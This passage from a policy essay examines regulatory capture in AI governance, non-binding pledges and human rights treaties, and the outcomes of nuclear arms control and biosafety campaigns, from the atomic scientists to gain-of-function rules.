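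Public records show who gets access. Industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their interviewees said that 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Neither figure shows whether an official changed a decision afterwards. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence companies had.

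Opponents of AI safety advocacy use "capture" to describe a different worry, that established companies will support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out new competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on this use of rules. One interviewee thought it irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, since few newcomers could pay for one anyway. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make this accusation, because weaker rules would suit them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that a central AI regulator could come under pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens, even if nobody were corrupt. Capture of this kind would mean rules that are too strict.

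In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They chose 25 at random from stories they had collected, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent.

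Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the team's own set of articles but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The team's set came from researchers who were already discussing capture, so it probably overstates how common both are. But lobbying can hardly be as rare as it is in the Reuters articles, since advocacy came up as a leading channel in 13 of the 17 interviews. Private meetings seldom make the news, so an analysis of news reports probably undercounts lobbying.

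The 27 mechanisms are also very broad, and include hyping a technology, breaking existing copyright or privacy law, and a government repeating industry arguments. Some of this may be objectionable without having changed any policy. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an instance would count as capture only if someone also showed that it had led to a harmful policy. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they chose none of the same mechanisms until they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent or causes of capture. But they also urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support.

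Amenta and colleagues' standard for crediting a campaign, which requires evidence that its influence changed a plan, a text or a vote, should apply to companies as well. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with the dates of meetings and the companies' written proposals would provide better evidence than interviews or headlines.

### Officials who do not know what rule to write

Some symbolic answers may come from honest uncertainty. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts disagreed about others, such as innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. If specialists disagree this much about the purpose of a law, a legislature's hesitation isn't proof of bad faith. A minister who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and strict rules would certainly be costly may also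 regard a pledge as a proportionate answer.

Lack of staff makes it harder for officials to resolve the uncertainty. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek help from experts, who often work for the dominant companies. The article warns that lawmakers who regulate in haste may expose the public to regulatory capture. One can accept this argument for caution without believing that AI is safe, and advocates should take it seriously. But a government that postpones a law without hiring independent experts will be just as dependent on the companies when it returns to the subject.

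Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical capacity in government and research funding from outside industry. These changes might still not produce the strict rules that some advocates want. The former congressional staffer told the researchers that technical staff sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies also help pay for some of these posts, so it may be unclear whether advice became milder because the adviser knew more or because of who paid the salary.

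Uncertainty is a more convincing explanation when the government acts to reduce it, for example by funding tests and setting a date to reconsider. It also explains some refusals better than others. Officials need a defensible way to judge a model's dangers in advance before they can license it, but to require incident reports they need only define a serious incident and say who must be told. A government that cites uncertainty when it refuses licensing may well be sincere, but if it also refuses incident reporting, uncertainty is probably not the main reason.

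### Empty promises and human rights

Human rights campaigners have long dealt with governments that sign treaties and then do nothing. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and six United Nations treaties, including those on torture, civil and political rights, and the rights of children. Each treaty has a committee that gathers information, but none of the treaties provides for penalties. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

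For each state and year, the researchers scored murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, using the annual reports of the US State Department and, as a second source, Amnesty International. They then tested whether the score was related to how many of the six treaties the state had ratified and to how many international non-governmental organisations had members there. Their main model controlled for the state's past repression, income, trade, population and level of democracy.

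States that had ratified more treaties had somewhat worse records, other things being equal. The link stopped being statistically significant when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, so it is safer to conclude that ratification brought no improvement than that it did harm. They suggest that a treaty can give a government cover for further repression, but they could not distinguish this from a treaty merely failing to stop repression already under way. They also checked whether records looked worse because ratification attracted closer scrutiny. In a sample of 15 states, the State Department's coverage of torture did not systematically grow after a state ratified the torture convention.

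Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that membership in international organisations was linked to better human rights practice, even after allowing for differences between years. They call the combination a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties because doing so requires little of them and makes them look respectable. As more governments ratify, human rights become the accepted standard, and activists can use that standard to embarrass any government, including one that never signed. In Chile, for instance, activists worked with Amnesty International to publicise forced disappearances. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also cite Daniel Thomas's study of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which socialist governments treated as an empty commitment. Independent groups treated the commitment as real and used the text to press for political change.

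The statistics support only part of this account. The researchers counted international organisations of all kinds, and citizens of one state belonged to more than 3,000 of them. A high count may partly reflect a society that is more open in ways the measure of democracy misses. The model estimates the effects of treaties and organisations separately, so it does not show that activists achieved more where the government had signed. The claim that the promise itself helped them rests on the case histories.

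Later research is somewhat more hopeful about the treaties. Beth Simmons argued in 2006 that they matter most in countries that have experienced democratic accountability. In *Making Human Rights a Reality*, Hafner-Burton sees more promise in working with states that have committed resources to protecting rights.

AI safety advocates could use a company's pledge as activists used the Helsinki text, but would often find it harder to prove a breach. Unlike torture, a skipped safety test leaves no victim who can testify until something goes wrong. Most witnesses are company employees, who may lose their jobs if they speak. Advocates also have less time than the two decades the treaty study covers.

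### Conditions under which a promise hardens

The treaties had monitoring bodies but no penalties, and ratifying them did not by itself improve conduct. One useful feature is therefore unlikely to be enough to make a promise bind. The five conditions below are a checklist drawn from the research above. An outsider can check each one, but nobody has tested them as a set on AI pledges, and a promise that meets all five could still fail. The example is again the pledge by five companies to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

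- A deadline. If the companies promise results before each release, anyone can see when they have missed the date. If they promise to "work towards" testing, they can never quite be late. A fixed date for ministers to review the pledge also makes it harder to use a committee for indefinite delay.
- A named enforcer. One office has the job of acting on a breach, with staff and a budget for it. When several departments share the task, each can leave it to the others.
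- A reporting duty. The companies must file what they tested, how they tested it and what they found, in a form that lets readers compare one model with the next. The government or an independent body should set that form. Otherwise the companies will decide what counts as compliance, as the employers in Lauren Edelman's study did.
- An outside monitor. Someone with access to the models checks the reports and can publish the findings. The company should not be able to dismiss the monitor or cut off the money, since Wei and colleagues heard concerns that AI auditors may not be independent enough.
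- A penalty. Breaking the promise must cost a company more than keeping it. A fine or a blocked release would do, and so might the loss of a government contract. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but has no legal force, so any penalty would have to come from customers, investors, staff or a later law.

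## What became of the demands of nuclear scientists and the peace movement?

Three campaigns over nuclear weapons each won part of what they asked for, but none stopped the arms race at the time. The atomic scientists of 1945 and 1946 got civilian control of nuclear research in the United States but not international control of the bomb. The campaign against nuclear testing led to a treaty that ended most radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign of the 1980s got a nonbinding resolution through one house of Congress. During that campaign, President Reagan defended an offer on missiles that most observers thought insincere. The offer became a binding treaty six years after he made it, but historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

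### The atomic scientists, 1945–46

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, left the United States with a new industry and no law on who should run it. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the US Army supported and had helped draft. The bill would have put a commission of military and civilian experts in charge of all forms of atomic energy. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the American Physical Society.

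Many of the project's scientists wanted civilians in charge and, with the war over, wanted to exchange research freely again. They also wanted an international authority to control atomic energy, because they expected other countries to build bombs within a few years. But the scientists were divided over the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, those who found it acceptable included Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The complaints came from staff at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

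The objectors ran a publicity campaign and lobbied in Washington. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to argue against the bill, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, published an appeal for public involvement in the journal *Science*. The sociologist David Meyer suggests in *How to Save the World* that experts turn to the public when they are losing the argument inside government, because the losing side gains by bringing in more people. This fits 1945, when the army and the leaders of the Manhattan Project had already endorsed the bill.

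President Truman had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, but withdrew his support as opposition grew. Senator Brien McMahon held daily hearings and introduced a substitute on 20 December. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which cites Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement, says McMahon's first version represented the scientists' views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military.

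Congress gave him part of what he wanted. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to a commission of five civilians but also created a military liaison committee. The act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, so its secrecy rules were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated.

The demand for international control reached the United Nations. In June 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would inspect nuclear activities in every country and own or manage the most dangerous ones. The Soviet Union wanted the existing American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violators. The talks failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

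On Schumaker's five levels, the demand for civilian control reached output, because the new commission took over and ran the laboratories and factories. The scientists can claim some of the credit, since the early McMahon draft shows that a bill's content moved towards their views, although several legislators had also opposed the first bill. Any impact on the danger itself is harder to find. Y-12 National Security Complex's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge* describes how the Oak Ridge plant continued to produce uranium-235 ever faster under civilian managers and took on more weapons work. The demand for international control reached the agenda but went no further.

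Many of the scientists stayed in politics. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, which still exists, and some became government advisers with security clearance. Advisers could see classified information and talk to decision-makers, but they could not repeat that information in public, and the government could withdraw their clearance. Oppenheimer advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, a weapon about a thousand times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. His career as an adviser ended in 1954 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance.

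Scientists without such posts were also under pressure. The historian Jessica Wang describes how loyalty investigations in the late 1940s discouraged scientists from campaigning in public. After that, scientists who wanted to influence nuclear policy had good reason to work quietly inside government.

### The ban on nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban on testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In January 1958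 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 signatures from many countries.

A complete test ban would have ended the fallout and made it much harder to develop new types of weapon. Parents worried about radioactive milk cared mainly about the fallout, while many of the scientists cared at least as much about limiting new weapons.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy faced pressure to resume, partly so that weapons designers could try out small battlefield bombs (National Security Archive, 2003). The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 and the United States followed.

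The negotiators' main technical problem was detecting underground tests, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. On-site inspections could have settled doubtful cases, but the United States insisted on seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three (Martin 2011, *Calling to Halt*).

The three governments then agreed to ban the tests they could monitor from a distance. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

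Even this treaty had opponents. Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told the US Senate that "the signing was a mistake", and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force saw "net disadvantages" for the military, Time reported. LeMay went along with the treaty because the government had already initialled it. The administration also won over the military chiefs by promising an energetic programme of underground tests.

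The usual published counts, rounded here, show what happened next:

| | Tests before the treaty | Tests after the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 330, two-thirds of them above ground or under water | about 700, all underground |
| Soviet Union | about 220, nearly all in the atmosphere | about 490, all underground |

France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Fallout still dropped sharply. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from test fallout fell by around 95 per cent between its 1963 peak and 2000.

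The campaign therefore reached all five levels on one of its aims. Officials heard the scientists and took up the issue, governments adopted a treaty and kept to it, and the harm shrank. The campaign failed even at the policy level on its other aim, stopping the development of new weapons.

Judgements of the treaty depend on which aim the writer considers. Békés (2018), judging it as an environmental measure, calls it one of the greatest diplomatic successes in history. The New York Review of Books (1970) called it the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion" because it seemed to promise control over nuclear weapons but did not deliver it.

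Meyer goes further and argues that arms control has protected the arms race, because the treaty removed the part of testing that frightened the public and so let the weapons programmes continue with less opposition. The argument is plausible, but the totals in the table make it look stronger than it is. The United States tested for 29 years after the treaty and 18 years before it, so its yearly average rose only from about 18 tests to about 24. The Soviet average hardly changed. Without the treaty, much of the later testing might have taken place in the open air.

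*The Nuclear Club* treats the treaty as one of three agreements that together set the rules for who may have nuclear technology, along with a treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A campaigner in 1963 could not have known the treaty would later serve this purpose, and would have had to decide whether to celebrate or keep pressing for the remaining demands. Most of the public stopped worrying about tests.

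Pauling's advocacy led a Senate subcommittee on internal security to order him to appear in 1960, and it won him the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1963. Other scientists worked through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from East and West met informally. *Scientists, Transnational Networks, and the Complexity of Nuclear Histories* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats Pugwash as an important actor in the Cold War but says historians know remarkably little about the impact of such groups.

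The dispute also changed what scientists could say with authority. Paul Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the US government dealt with scientific critics. The government questioned the loyalty of those who made moral arguments for disarmament, and it answered technical arguments by promoting scientists such as Teller who made technical arguments against it. At other times it tried to co-opt the critics' arguments. Scientists found it harder to fight back because they saw themselves as objective and apolitical.

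Rubinson (2016) argues in *Redefining Science* that many activist scientists kept to technical arguments because officials dismissed moral ones as "emotional" and unscientific. This weakened their position, because experts can disagree on a technical question, such as whether seismographs can detect a small explosion, and a government can pick the experts it prefers. The scientists also gave up the moral argument against threatening to kill millions of civilians, which later drew crowds of protesters to Central Park.

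Rubinson's dissertation concludes that the struggle ended in the "consistent defeat" of the scientists' dissent. That seems too strong for the test ban. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* presents the treaty as the culmination of elite physicists' efforts to use their influence as advisers to get stricter arms control. They got a treaty that went about as far as their technical case for monitoring could take it. Rubinson is right if he means that scientists failed to get disarmament, but by that standard almost every campaign in this history failed.

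### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote a short proposal titled *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She had entered the field as a typist at a research institute in Stockholm, where she learned about the dispute over whether to allow seven inspections or three and wondered why nobody had settled on five. In the proposal, she called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. She saw this as a first step towards disarmament, and wrote the proposal so that people without technical training could understand it.

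In November 1980, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts backed a nuclear freeze by about three to two. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the measure passed in 30 of the districts' 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan. Reagan's officials then talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, which alarmed many people who had never protested before. In June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest protest the country had seen.

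Several states held referendums on the freeze that November. Maar counts nine, while Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, counts ten plus the District of Columbia. They agree that the freeze lost only in Arizona. About 18 million people voted, according to Martin, and 60 per cent were in favour.

Support for a nuclear freeze was broad but shallow. Martin cites a poll in which 72 per cent of Americans favoured one, but the figures roughly reversed if it would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage. The campaign softened its demand in response, before Congress took it up. In California its main funder, the businessman Harold Willens, had the ballot text changed to add a promise of verification and remove a call to spend weapons money on social needs. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48.

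The White House treated the freeze as a serious political problem. In an April 1982 memo found by Maar, an aide, Red Cavaney, advised against ridiculing people who supported the freeze for moral reasons. Another aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to use the word "freeze", because otherwise it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Officials also campaigned against the referendums. In Wisconsin they pressed the governor, sent speakers and placed newspaper articles.

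Reagan could answer the protesters by pointing to his own arms control offers. In the "zero option" of November 1981, he proposed to cancel the American missiles due for deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its medium-range missiles. He also proposed cuts in long-range missiles, particularly land-based ones, in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw both offers as attempts to stall arms control.

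Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions in early 1982, sooner than the organisers wanted. Cortright explains that the campaign had planned to build support in the districts for several years before it proposed any legislation. Once politicians had acted, it had little choice but to go along. The House narrowly rejected one version in August 1982 and passed another in May 1983, by which time it had several loopholes:

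- It was not binding.
- It left the two governments to decide when and how a freeze would begin.
- It covered only weapons for which both sides could agree on verification.
- Either side could revoke the freeze if negotiated reductions did not follow within a set time.

The Senate rejected even this version later in the year. Within weeks of the House vote, both chambers approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. Legislators could tell some voters that they had supported the freeze and others that they had supported the MX.

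In March 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars" and doubted that it could work. Teller had written to Reagan the previous July that such technology would be an effective reply to the freeze. The plan let Reagan say that he too wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which made it harder for the campaign to present itself as the only alternative to an endless arms race. But the letter does not prove that Reagan announced the plan to counter the freeze, because missile defense also appealed to his own dislike of nuclear weapons.

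By the end of 1983, the freeze had reached the agenda level and received a symbolic response at the policy level. No agency had anything to enforce, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. Whether the campaign had an impact depends on how much it contributed to the arms reductions that followed. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. In the freeze proposal, Forsberg had put the two countries' arsenals at more than 50,000 weapons. Meyer puts the current total at about 12,000, held by nine countries.

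Maar argues that the campaign forced a reluctant administration to rethink arms control or face trouble at the next election. He points to the change in Reagan's language. In 1984 Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in his 1985 inaugural address he called for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, think Reagan had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, so his private beliefs cannot explain the change. According to a review of William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), Knoblauch takes a middle position, neither claiming that protest forced Reagan to negotiate against his will nor calling the movement a failure for missing its goals.

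The White House memos are strong evidence that the campaign changed what the administration said, but weaker evidence that it changed what the administration offered the Soviet Union, because most of the memos Maar quotes concern speeches, newspaper articles and Catholic voters. Cortright suggests a more direct route, in which members of Congress, under pressure from constituents who supported the freeze, demanded that the White House moderate its bargaining position. To confirm this, a historian would have to identify an American position that changed after such a demand.

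The terms of the 1987 treaty closely resemble the zero option, which Reagan offered in 1981, before the Central Park march and the state referendums but while hundreds of thousands of Europeans were demonstrating against the missiles. If protest influenced the offer, European protesters probably deserve more of the credit than American ones. The offer became binding because Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was willing to accept it. Martin thinks Reagan meant his proposals to calm critics at home, but argues that this mattered less than the opening they gave Gorbachev. Harrison likewise estimates that protest contributed more to Reagan's change of position than to the treaties.

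The freeze campaign declined after 1984. Its political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan, but the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won easily. The campaign later merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

Maar blames the missile defence plan and the politicians who used the campaign's popularity without sharing its commitment. Martin blames the lack of a militant wing, which left politicians with little reason to make concessions to the moderates. Meyer's 1993 article *Institutionalizing Dissent*, which uses the freeze to study how American political institutions cope with dissident movements, offers a more general explanation. In Meyer's account, mass protest begins when people lose faith in the experts and officials who normally manage nuclear policy, and fades when those experts and officials seem able to manage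 the problem again, even if they have not solved it. A government that responds to protesters therefore makes it harder for them to keep protesting.

Meyer agrees with Maar that the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, and that this helped Gorbachev carry out his reforms, but they interpret the campaign's decline differently. Maar thinks the administration took away the campaign's momentum. Meyer sees the decline as what normally happens when a movement gets a partial response, and he advises organisers to claim modest gains as victories. But the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, so the campaign was losing strength when there were no negotiations to reassure anyone. This is a difficulty for Meyer's account, although Reagan's softer language may have been enough to reassure people.

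Cortright, who directed SANE at the time and so has a stake in the answer, disputes that the wider movement faded. SANE's membership kept rising after 1984, and a separate campaign helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. In 1985 freeze activists turned to a narrower demand, that Congress refuse to fund nuclear tests. They lobbied for several years before Congress cut off the money. The last American test took place in September 1992, 35 years after Pauling began collecting signatures.

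## What became of warnings about dangerous biology?

Three campaigns over dangerous biology each won restrictions that changed what laboratories or farmers did, but the restrictions applied only where someone had the power to enforce them. Molecular biologists in the 1970s drafted safety rules for their own experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposed them on the laboratories it funded. Scientists worried about engineered viruses won a funding pause in 2014, followed by a review process that examined only four projects. European campaigners against genetically modified crops persuaded supermarkets and several national governments, and approvals of new crops stopped for about five years.

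### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA in bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might spread to people.

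In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines. No law backed the moratorium, yet laboratories appear to have followed it. Few could do the experiments at the time, and those that could needed their peers' good opinion to get grants and publish.

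In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would keep putting off a few experiments. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

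The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the research. When Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without permission, the NIH took away some of his grants. Companies did not need NIH grants, so for them the guidelines were voluntary. But in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

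Several bills in Congress that year would have done the same for the whole country. Many biologists who had supported the moratorium and won a substantive response from the NIH lobbied against these bills. They feared that a statute would be hard to loosen if the danger turned out to be small. Their lobbying helped defeat the bills. Senator Edward Kennedy gave up on his own in the autumn, and none of the others passed.

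From 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Supporters say the change followed the evidence. Specialists in infectious disease who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself.

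The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists got this reassuring answer by concentrating on whether one weakened strain could escape and start an epidemic, while paying much less attention to other organisms, industrial production and deliberate use in weapons. She argues that the rules also loosened because researchers and companies were in a hurry to use the technique and wanted to prevent legislation.

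Later experience mostly supports the NIH on accidents. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments, and nobody has established that one of them started an epidemic, although some people suspect that Covid-19 began that way. The NIH also kept some restrictions. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, NIH-funded scientists still need the NIH director's approval to deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria, one of the experiments that worried Berg in 1974. Wright has the stronger case on weapons. The Soviet Union secretly engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which conditions on American grants could not have prevented.

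The guidelines are still a condition of funding, and they require institutions to register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers natural pathogens as well as modified organisms. The policy would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else paid for the project. NIH asked the public how to encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* confirms that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. The only legal penalties for poor biosafety come from a programme that regulates listed pathogens and toxins. The 1977 bills would have closed this gap in oversight.

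### Engineered viruses

At a meeting in early 2012, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether two teams should publish experiments that altered a lethal bird flu virus, potentially allowing it to spread between people. The board had earlier recommended removing some details, but now voted for full publication. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) follows the dispute from that meeting. Supporters said such experiments helped health officials recognise dangerous strains and stock the right vaccines. Critics feared that someone would copy the methods, or that a virus would escape.

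Virologists call this work gain-of-function research, a term that also covers many harmless experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the dangerous experiments carried a real risk of a pandemic and had uncertain benefits. In July 2014 he helped organise a meeting of about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, but others thought that went too far, so in their joint statement they asked for a careful comparison of risks and benefits before such research went ahead. Hundreds of scientists signed it. Hundreds also signed a rival statement, organised by the virologist Vincent Racaniello, that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

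A few months later the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It planned to assess the risks and benefits before deciding what to fund in future, much as the Cambridge statement had asked. The campaign was lucky with its timing. In the weeks before the meeting, an accident at a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. Arturo Casadevall, who was at the meeting, credits luck with much of the press attention. The accidents may have influenced the decision as much as the critics' argument did, but the critics had a proposal ready when officials needed one.

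The pause affected 21 projects, according to GAO. Some scientists thought it too broad. Christopher Brooke, a virologist in Illinois, told Undark that he lost several months on a flu strain he considered low-risk. Others thought it too narrow. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know published emails about an NIH committee that placed work at a laboratory in Wuhan outside the pause (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). Some of the hybrid viruses built there later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. Officials and their critics still dispute whether that counts as gain-of-function research, and the mouse results are not evidence that the experiments caused Covid-19.

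In 2017 the government lifted the pause and created a review panel in the Department of Health and Human Services. Its official record, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, comes from the department's preparedness agency and lists every project that the panel considered:

| Referred | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Funded with conditions |
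| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu in mammals | Funded with conditions |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Funded without the dangerous part |
| 2024 | Details not published | Not funded |

GAO and ASPR describe the 2019 decision differently, but in both accounts the government did not fund the dangerous work. According to GAO, the panel would have accepted that work with extra precautions, but the NIH funded the project only after the researchers had switched to safer methods. ASPR records that the panel found the dangerous part unacceptable.

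The panel had done only four reviews, but few laboratories do this work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the advisory board, estimates that perhaps a dozen do worldwide, with a handful in the United States. The referral process is better evidence of a problem. The panel could examine only what a funding agency sent it, and its advice did not bind that agency. Agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, but nobody had defined the phrase. One expert told the auditors it could mean either more likely than not or certain. GAO concluded that the department could not be sure it was seeing all the relevant proposals.

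The department also kept the panel's membership secret, partly because staff had received threats, so the auditors could not assess its expertise. The panel reviewed only research that the department might fund, although the advisory board had recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of who paid.

Dangerous work could therefore avoid review if a funder read the definition narrowly or if the money was private, and reviewed work could be rejected for reasons unrelated to danger. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened version of the original Covid-19 virus. The team spent hundreds of hours on the paperwork and learned in July 2024 that the panel had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The dates fit the fourth project in the table. Imperiale said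 he would need more information to judge whether the work was dangerous, but thought the review had been too slow.

The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in May 2024, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

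The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment when they could seriously harm society. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Borderline projects must go to a single independent review body. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years (United States Government, 2026).

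The new policy partly corrects one weakness that the auditors found. Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no danger, which could catch a dangerous project that nobody referred. Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of this research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He particularly likes that borderline cases get a review instead of depending on a fixed list.

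The policy's wording is still contentious. Officials call it "a single, clear standard" in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch, who wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

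The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies apply it. They had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, but it is unclear whether they met either deadline. The 2025 suspension continues until both the review body and the guidance are in place.

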